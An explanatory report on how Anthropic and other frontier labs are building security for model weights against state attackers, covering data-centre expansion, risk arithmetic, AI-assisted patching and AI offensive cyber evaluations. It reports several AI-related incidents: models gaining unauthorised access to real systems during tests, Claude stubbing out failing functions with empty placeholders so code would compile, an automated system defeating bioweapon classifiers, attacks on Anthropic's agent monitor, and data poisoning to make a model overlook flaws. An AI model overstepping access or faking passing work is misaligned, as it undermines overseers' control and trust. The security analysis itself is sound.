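The main security goal still on the roadmap is called "Leveling up across the board". Anthropic has a list of important improvements to its internal systems and aims to make a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. In October it added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres. It also wants to have a central record of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search that record for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

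As worded, the hardening goal allows serious gaps. Anthropic says that security depends on the weakest link, so a company that fixes most of the weaknesses on a list may still be open to a state that finds one it has not fixed. Anthropic also says that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening deadline may fall several months later. Under the 2025 policy, a model with this effect on AI research would probably have required state-proof security.

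"Plausible" is much weaker than a forecast, and the automation could come years later. But the weights may become dangerous to lose before then. A review of the February report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating it completely (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

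Anthropic has a stronger model in-house than any it sells, so a thief who broke in now could take a model that no customer can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company trained the model, known only as Model 2, for internal purposes. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a measure of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

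### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other four companies' 2025 policies differ mainly in how clearly they identify the attacker that security has to stop. These policies may have changed since.

Google DeepMind followed RAND's scale most closely. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. SL4 was its highest recommendation, one level below SL5. The framework set targets but did not record which level Google had reached.

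OpenAI required stronger security for models that it rated High in a dangerous capability. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework listed types of control, including access management, supply-chain security and independent audits, but did not tie them to a RAND level. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI described some of the defences around its weights, including access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme against insider threats. These defences resemble several of Anthropic's ten controls.

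In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict access to models that posed a critical risk and to prevent their theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition lets Meta decide how much to spend on security. Theft is not an issue for models whose weights Meta publishes.

xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That is roughly the attacker Anthropic has in mind for ASL-3, but xAI gave much less detail about how it would stop one.

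### What outsiders have checked

Most of the outside scrutiny has not been about protecting model weights from states. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has fixed some of them. METR's review of the section on automated research drew on passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report but did not request one for the August report.

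Such reviews matter because a company can be wrong about its own safeguards for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of what they would have caught. These filters do not protect the model weights, but a security control could also fail unnoticed.

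*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are at about SL3. This is an expert judgement, and no published test of the companies' defences supports it. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders suggests that the estimate is slightly generous. So does RAND's decision to publish a plan for reaching SL3 as late as August 2026, although RAND may also have had smaller developers in mind.

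In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment. Representative Greg Casar demanded information in August and later wrote again because he considered the replies incomplete. One of the unresolved questions in his follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) is which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer would help to show how well the company has separated its model weights from the rest of its network.

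On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and for information about the companies' defences against such attempts. The Reuters journalist Alper noted in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of weight theft are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have often accused Chinese companies of training models on their models' answers.

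The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none seems to have published an answer since. Khanna belongs to the minority party in the House and cannot compel them to answer. Full public answers would also help attackers, which is one reason Anthropic redacts its documents. It shares the unredacted roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and the Trust. A confidential review by qualified outsiders would avoid this risk, and METR's work on other parts of the Risk Reports suggests that companies can arrange one.

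| Company | Public commitment | Claimed as done | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A strong majority of a hardening list by 1 July 2027; central records of AI development by 1 January 2027 | Protection against most non-state attackers; a prototype of isolated working | Ten named controls, some with redacted caveats; a log of changed goals; METR's findings on monitoring |
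| OpenAI | Stronger controls for models rated High (2025) | Access controls, outflow limits, monitoring and an insider-threat programme (2025) | The types of measure, but not their strength |
| Google DeepMind | SL3 or SL4 recommended for models that accelerate or automate AI research (2025) | No level given in the framework | The target levels |
| Meta | Protection as far as feasible and commercially practicable (2025) | No level given in the framework | Little beyond the wording |
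| xAI | Protection against motivated non-state actors (2025) | Security sufficient for that purpose (2025) | Little beyond the claim |

### Who is on track

Anthropic has largely kept to its own timetable. It finished a new method of testing its safeguards almost three months early and a set of policy proposals a week late, and it completed the isolation project after extending its deadline by four and a half months. But a company can meet all its goals and still not be ready for state attackers in time if none of those goals is to stop them.

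A harder test is whether a laboratory could have SL5 ready by the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. On the illustrative 42-month schedule, a laboratory that began in April 2026 would finish in October 2029. By now it would have settled its main requirements and would be designing secure accelerators with a chip vendor, planning a shielded site and having its first custodians vetted. Anthropic's inventory and prototype are roughly what such a laboratory might have produced in its first six months. The company has published nothing comparable on accelerators or vetting, and its goals for data-centre security are only weeks old. It could still finish by late 2029 if that work is under way unannounced or starts very soon. The other four laboratories have published too little to place them on the schedule.

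No company has shown that its defences are on track to be ready by the time they may be needed. On an illustrative schedule in which AI can automate research by early 2027, a laboratory that was on track would now be within months of SL4. Anthropic reported in August that no frontier developer could yet stop states that use new zero-day chains, and its public roadmap gives no date by which it expects to do so. On the same schedule, even a laboratory that started in April 2026 would lack SL5 for about two and a half years after its models could automate research.

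## New data centres and suppliers added while security is being built

A laboratory that spends three or four years on reaching SL5 will have far more computers to protect at the end than at the start. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025 (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Each new site, chip type, cloud partner and contractor can give an attacker another route to the weights.

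### More power and more owners

Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors about its rival, so Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic went from the equivalent of about 209,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to more than a million a year later.

Almost all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, then added CoreWeave and a direct competitor, SpaceX/xAI, in 2026. Anthropic's models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports a deal for up to two gigawatts of AMD chips as well. The trade publication Converge Digest notes that this spread keeps Anthropic from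 depending on any single supplier. Anthropic also has to check several kinds of hardware and negotiate security features with several manufacturers as a result.

The sums suggest that the growth will continue. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers one laboratory's commitments. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz (2026) cited a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, though much of that pays for things other than frontier models.

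Growth in power overstates growth in the number of sites an attacker can target, because the sites are getting bigger. The largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total power roughly tripled in 2025. If the capacity of its typical site grew as fast as the record, it needed only about 40 per cent more sites.

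The number of companies involved in each site may matter more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the arrangements for five new Anthropic sites totalling 1,428 megawatts. Project companies set up by several developers own the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the space and supplies it to Anthropic along with some operating services. Another company, created for the purpose, buys the Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Before either happened, someone would have to make sure that no weights remained on the racks, and the contracts need to specify who.

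### Which sites hold the weights

A computer needs a model's weights to train the model, answer questions with it or study its internals. Every data centre that serves a model to customers therefore holds at least one copy of the weights. An office, a data-labelling firm or a cluster for small experiments does not need a copy. The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft rely on this difference.

Laboratories don't publish lists of the sites that hold their weights, and power figures are a poor substitute, since one data centre can serve several customers. But selling a model clearly spreads copies of it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Epoch AI estimates that this took up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025. The machines on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. A developer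 may have no operational control over such machines, so it has to trust the partner's security.

A model that a laboratory keeps for internal use, like the one Anthropic trained this year, only has to run at as many sites as its researchers need. The most valuable weights could therefore be kept in the fewest places, even while the company expands quickly. It is not publicly known whether any laboratory restricts them in this way.

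### A contractor's way in

A supplier that holds no weights can still give outsiders access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, which it considers capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and used it regularly from then on, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

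The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, added that the users guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from another supplier, the training start-up Mercor.

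The users could send the model questions and read its answers, but the weights stayed on servers they did not control. Fortune nevertheless called the model "leaked" in its headline. Anthropic could end the users' access, but it could not have recalled a stolen copy of the weights. The company found no indication that the activity had reached its own systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, but the claim that the group did not use the model for hacking comes from an anonymous source. This is probably the incident Anthropic described in August, in which contractors had access to the model for about two weeks, though the accounts differ on how they got in.

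David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a lapse was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The same reasoning applies to weights if more sites mean more people with access to them. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. That doesn't follow, because one contractor's weak controls are little evidence of what an intelligence service has done, and even less evidence about the weights.

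### How risk adds up across sites

Suppose each site that holds weights has a 2 per cent chance per year of a breach that exposes them, and that the sites fail independently. The number is invented. The chance of at least one breach somewhere is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the yearly chance for one site and n is the number of sites. Five sites give 9.6 per cent and twenty give 33 per cent. A laboratory that grew from five sites to twenty would have to cut the risk at each one from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent just to keep its total risk where it was.

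Real sites do not fail independently, because they often share management software, login systems and the laboratory's own code. One flaw in any of these could expose every site. In the table, the risk for each site stays at 2 per cent, but the portion that comes from a single shared flaw varies.

| Source of each site's 2% risk | At least one breach, 5 sites | At least one breach, 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
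| All local and independent | 9.6% | 33% |
| About half local, half shared | 5.9% | 19% |
| All shared | 2% | 2% |

When sites share software, a breach of at least one site becomes less likely, but a breach of every site at once becomes much more likely. This lowers the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Each new site adds its own local weaknesses, such as a careless guard or a badly configured machine, while a shared flaw counts only once. In the middle row, perfect shared software would reduce the figure for twenty sites only from 19 to 18 per cent.

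This comparison understates the risk from shared software, because attackers choose their targets. A flaw that opens twenty sites is worth more effort than one that opens a single site, and each additional site gives attackers another way to reach the shared systems. If this raised the yearly chance of a shared failure from 1 to 10 per cent, the total yearly chance of failure for twenty sites would be 27 per cent. Closing nineteen of them would still leave 11 per cent, so the laboratory would do better to secure the shared software first.

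Using several suppliers can reduce or increase risk, depending on how a laboratory combines them. An attacker has to defeat both of the SL5 draft's paired encryption devices, which come from different makers. If each device has a 2 per cent chance of being defeated and the risks are independent, the chance of an attacker defeating both is 0.04 per cent. If a laboratory keeps copies of its weights with two cloud providers, the attacker needs to defeat only one, and under the same assumptions the risk is about 4 per cent.

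### Why Anthropic added data-centre goals

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres. It said both matter more as it builds more of its own data centres and uses more "bare-metal" machines, where the customer's software runs directly on the hardware without the cloud provider's usual layer of software in between. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider looks after the building and the lowest layers of software. Anthropic is taking over part of that work, so it needs skills that Amazon and Google have built up over many years.

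Anthropic's security goals came eleven months after it announced its $50 billion plan for American infrastructure, and after the first of the leased Google chips had arrived. The contracts may have covered physical security from the start. But most of the improvements are not due until 1 July 2027, and Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for the chips by that summer. Most of the chips will therefore be in place at about the time Anthropic aims to have hardened its sites.

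### What today's orders fix for 2028

Anthropic has leased the Google chips for five years, so those that arrive in 2026 and 2027 will stay under contract until 2031 or 2032. The first were already going into service by August 2026, too soon for the March draft of SL5 to have influenced their design. If the chips lack a feature that SL5 requires, Anthropic will have to compensate in software, keep its most sensitive weights off them or pay for replacements while the lease runs.

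Buildings commit a laboratory for longer. At Lake Mariner, one of the five new sites, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. The developer receives rent only once it delivers a building, so it loses money if the tenant asks for thicker walls or shielding during construction.

Much of the data centre capacity that will operate in 2028 is already under construction. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. To reach a gigawatt by the end of 2028, the slowest builder would have had to start by mid-2025, while the fastest could start as late as the end of 2027. Epoch AI's list includes only projects on which work has begun, and four of its five largest planned sites are due in 2028.

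New Carlisle should reach about 1,925 megawatts in 2028, and nearly half of that capacity is still to come, so Anthropic and Amazon could build some of the remaining halls to a stricter design. A laboratory that wants SL5 only for internal work may need just one suitable facility and wouldn't have to convert every site it uses.

### The case for building new

New construction could even make the weights safer, because designers can plan from the start for the shielding that Thiergart and colleagues call for. A company signing its first contracts can also extend its security requirements down the supply chain, as far as the fourth or fifth tier, before anyone orders parts. In an old data centre, it would have to renegotiate those contracts and rebuild around machines that are earning money. A secure new site is therefore probably cheaper than an equally secure old one, although nobody seems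 to have published a comparison.

The benefit depends on moving the weights out of the old sites. In the example with independent risks, a laboratory that adds a perfectly secure sixth site to its five ordinary ones still has a 9.6 per cent chance of a breach each year. If it moves all its weights to two new sites with a risk of 0.5 per cent each, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

Developers are mostly competing on speed. When planning its Colossus 2 data centre, xAI projected that the site would reach a gigawatt 12 months after construction started, whereas the illustrative SL5 schedule allows six months for design and then 24 months for construction.

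Money is less of an obstacle. Nevo put the cost of purpose-built secure facilities at tens of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. However, those investors lent against years of promised lease payments, so a shielded site that stood partly idle until its owner activated SL5 would be harder to finance unless the laboratory or a government agreed to pay for it from the start.

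## How much of the build-out AI can speed up

A laboratory can try to catch up by using its own models to work on its security. The time this saves depends on how fast the models work and what else slows the build-out.

Suppose the build-out takes 36 months, with every step waiting for the one before, and 12 of those months are software work. If AI does that work ten times faster, the total falls by 30 per cent:

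24 + 12 ÷ 10 = 25.2 months

A faster model would save little additional time, because construction would still take 24 months even if the software work took none. If the software work runs alongside construction, the project takes 24 months with or without AI.

### The work AI can shorten

AI helps most with reading and writing code, since many copies of a model can work at once and a computer can test much of their work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the tasks of writing patches, checking code before release, simulating attacks, detecting threats and rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of programming error. A model can also read logs and look for mistakes in network configurations.

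AI can do much less about construction, chip manufacture, vetting, procurement and law. A model may draft a supply contract in minutes, but the supplier still has to agree to it. It may find errors in a chip design, but the factory will take as long as before to make the chip. In the IFP essay, software is one of five areas that need work for SL5, along with hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations such as counterintelligence.

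### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The best-documented attempt to use AI for defence is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gives access to the AI model Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

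Anthropic has not published how many of these vulnerabilities the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly, so outsiders cannot count the fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking the public to trust it.

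The figures are better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this code itself and publishes a running count (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings at 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
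| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, or about one for every sixty the models had flagged. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and it has confirmed many bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

The maintainers are another bottleneck. When Anthropic's tools can produce a patch, it sends the patch with its report (Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*), but someone still has to check that the patch works and breaks nothing else. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, have risen from about nine a month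 to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

Critics report even fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, with only 15 added since early September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's total of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. That total was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so it rose by about 200 in two months. By either count, fixes fell far behind the nearly 12,000 new findings in the same period.

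The backlog is less dangerous than it looks, because many of the findings are minor or wrong. Garrity found in September that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. The security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the total. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) relays a warning that the reviewed findings in an earlier batch were probably not a random sample.

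These errors are also why humans remain the bottleneck. The model rated one flaw in Temporal, a program for managing automated tasks, as critical. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. A laboratory that fixed its flaws in the order a model ranked them would spend much of its time on less serious ones.

A patch also protects nobody until users install it. In mid-October, Linux developers fixed a flaw that attackers could exploit remotely, but Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) noted that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October.

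### A laboratory's own code

A laboratory can fix its own code without waiting for volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Mozilla also found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These cases are probably a better guide to what a laboratory could do than the open-source figures. In February, Anthropic described Claude's code reviews as "extremely effective at securing Anthropic's systems", but it gave no numbers.

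But laboratories also run a lot of outside code, including the machine-learning platforms that RAND doubted would pass an SL4 review. They can wait for the maintainers to fix it, or fix and maintain a private version themselves. AI reduces the work of maintaining a private version, though each private change adds to what the laboratory has to review and keep up to date.

It is also unclear how many flaws are left to find. In October, OpenAI scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with an unreleased model. According to Hackaday, the scan found 2,300 possible bugs in ten days, and OpenAI reproduced 1,700 of them. If code that programmers have studied for decades still contains so many flaws, a laboratory with a much less studied codebase is unlikely to run out of them soon, and a state may need only one that the laboratory has missed.

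### Automated attacks on Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has also used AI to speed up the testing of its defences. It built a system that searches for ways around its classifiers, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons. It then compared the system with the people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses.

The comparison covered eight questions across three generations of classifiers, or 24 pairs. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic itself set the standard for success in February and judged the result, and it has promised a fuller account.

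This is only indirect evidence about the security of model weights. A system that attacks a filter can try many phrasings and quickly learn which work. An attack on a laboratory's network gives less feedback, may set off alarms and can depend on a bribed employee or an altered chip. The IFP essay proposes quarterly exercises in which US agencies would attack AI systems with zero-days, physical break-ins and deception of staff. AI could do some of the digital work but could not replace the break-ins. Finding weaknesses faster would also not, by itself, speed up fixing them.

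### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most striking speed-up so far is the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code that Anthropic acquired in December 2025. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes this causes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. With Claude, Sumner took 11 days and used about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's public prices.

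Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, worked at the same time. One copy wrote each piece of code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. He also had an unusually good way to check whether the new version behaved like the old one, because Bun's tests make more than a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in.

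Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun on 14 May, once it had passed every test, but he was not yet confident enough to release it. By 8 July, the team had put it through 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed 19 known regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had used the port since 17 June. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found that Bun's latest stable release was still the old version. The port took 45 days from the start of the work to its first use in Claude Code, about eight times faster than Sumner's estimate for human engineers. Counting only the 11 days up to the merge gives a factor of 33.

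At Bun's rates, porting a billion lines of a laboratory's code to Rust would cost about $310 million and take about 110 engineers six months. A large laboratory can afford that, and it would not need to port everything. The lack of good tests could be a bigger obstacle, because without them engineers can't easily check that the translated code behaves like the original. Porting to Rust also wouldn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords or badly set permissions.

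### New flaws and untrustworthy helpers

Machine-written code can introduce new flaws. One of Bun's regressions came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. The Rust compiler kept the line in the debugging version but dropped it from the version for users, so a feature that worked for the developers failed for everyone else. Earlier, when Sumner wanted all the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. In a security system, such a placeholder could be a password check that lets everyone in. Sumner stopped the replacements by changing the instructions for the reviewing copies of Claude.

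A compromised model is harder to guard against. To secure a network, a model needs access to code, logs and permissions, which an intruder also wants. Nevo warned in the IFP essay that relying on compromised AI systems would make software more vulnerable. An adversary could, for example, tamper with training data to teach a model to overlook a certain kind of flaw. Anthropic already counts AI systems among possible insiders.

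A second copy of the same model, like Bun's reviewers, can catch careless mistakes, but it may share a blind spot that came from training. A model from another developer would be a more independent check, for the same reason that the SL5 draft pairs encryption devices from different makers, but the laboratory would have to show its most sensitive code to a competitor's model. Anthropic's work on provable inference would not solve this problem, because signed outputs can reveal that a model was swapped but not that an adversary corrupted its training. The company now signs all its internal model traffic and has caught one harmless glitch this way.

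A careful laboratory will therefore keep human reviewers for the most sensitive changes, which limits the speed-up. Suppose human review takes up a third of the 24 months of software work in the illustrative SL5 schedule, and AI does the rest ten times faster. The work then takes 8 + 16 ÷ 10 = 9.6 months, which is 2.5 times faster overall.

### AI labour with emergency priority

Optimists can argue that a government would speed up SL5 if national security depended on it. It could waive permits, give secure facilities first claim on builders and chip factories, and help with vetting, while AI did the software work. xAI's one-year plan for Colossus 2 suggests that construction can already be quick, at least without SL5 shielding. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the US government launched Gold Eagle in July to find and patch vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed.

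The illustrative schedule takes 42 months without any acceleration, and the table below shows how much time AI and emergency priority might save. AI cuts the software work from 24 months to 9.6. In the wider case, it also halves the time for settling the design and for final installation and testing. Emergency priority cuts chip design from 18 months to 12, supplier contracts from 12 to 6, chip manufacture from 9 to 6 and the building from 24 to 12. Vetting still takes 18 months, and the final switch to SL5 still takes 6 months. All these savings are assumptions, and those for the building and the chips are generous.

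| Scenario | Months to SL5 | Finish after an October 2026 start | Last item to be ready before final testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 42 | April 2030 | Chips |
| AI on software only | 42 | April 2030 | Chips |
| AI on software, design and testing | 37.5 | November 2029 | Chips |
| Emergency priority without AI | 39 | January 2030 | Software |
| Emergency priority with the wider use of AI | 28.5 | February 2029 | Chips |

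Using AI only on software saves no time, because the laboratory is still waiting for chips. Emergency priority alone saves only three months, because the chips and the building then arrive before the software is ready. Combining emergency priority with the wider use of AI saves 13.5 months, nearly twice the sum of what each saves separately. The optimists are therefore right that the combination could bring SL5 forward by about a year.

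Most of that gain does not require very fast AI. In the combined scenario, the software can take 18 months without delaying the end date, so AI only has to cut the original 24 months by a quarter. Finishing the software even sooner, say in a week, would not bring the end date any closer. If the laboratory used existing chips instead of new ones, it would finish only three months earlier, because it would then be waiting for vetted staff. It would also fall short of the SL5 draft's requirements for accelerators.

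The February 2029 date assumes that the emergency began in October 2026, but no government has declared one. It also leaves out the pilot sites that Nevo wants to succeed before full-scale construction. If a government acts only after a theft or some other shock, the 28.5 months start then.

Laboratories also have to choose to use AI labour for security rather than for research or products. Anthropic considered a roadmap project on AI-assisted security tools, including automated patching, but did not choose it, though it may be doing such work anyway. The deadline for its hardening programme, the kind of work AI should speed up most, is still July 2027, although Anthropic added to the programme in October.

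A laboratory that uses AI for this work would benefit long before it reached SL5. In the scenario where AI speeds up only the software work, engineers could finish most of that work by about month 16 instead of month 30, but not the parts that depend on the new building and chips. For the roughly two years left before SL5, an attacker would find fewer flaws to exploit in the laboratory's software, but could still bribe an employee or tamper with a delivery of chips.

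## How fast AI offensive capability is growing

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models before and after release, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to take over one of its simulated company networks from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. On 1 December, the institute announced that two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every attempt they finished, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A laboratory that needs three or four years to build up its security will have to withstand whatever such models can do by then.

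### Four kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks are security puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". They are easy to mark and provide a long record of progress. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the success rate on apprentice-level tasks at under 9 per cent in 2023 and about 50 per cent in 2025. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

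Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation and gives away that there is a weakness to find. The model's training data may also have included old flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

Tests of vulnerability discovery largely avoid that problem. Researchers give a model real software and count the previously unknown flaws it finds. But the count depends on how much software they search and how many of the reported flaws turn out to be real. An attacker also still has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, so some tests measure exploit writing separately.

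On a cyber range (a simulated network), a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. This is closer to a real intrusion, but the institute's ranges have so far had no security staff to notice the attacker and respond.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it can complete at a stated success rate. This single number summarizes results from many tasks and allows comparison between models from different years. However, human time is a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI, which struggles with some quick tasks and easily completes some long ones.

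All four kinds of test cover only the digital part of an operation, not bribing employees or altering chips. They also don't show whether a model could move terabytes of data past a limit on outgoing data, as stealing model weights would require.

### From eight months to under five

The AI Security Institute's time horizons give the clearest picture of the pace. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute calculates them. The institute tests models on self-contained tasks in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From each model's results, it estimates the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate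 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The difference is larger than it sounds:

Growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold. Over the 42 months of the illustrative SL5 schedule, the horizon would grow about 38-fold at the slower rate and about 490-fold at the faster one. The institute stresses that its curve describes past results and is not a prediction.

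Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well after the institute lifted its token limit. In May, the institute could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, because its suite had become too easy. A model that solves every task might have a time horizon of 15 hours or 150.

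The estimates rest on few models, few long tasks and only a handful of human timings for the longest ones. But leaving out any single model moves the February figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software engineering, a broader skill. The agreement is only partly independent support, because METR sets different tasks but tests a similar selection of models.

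### What Mythos Preview found

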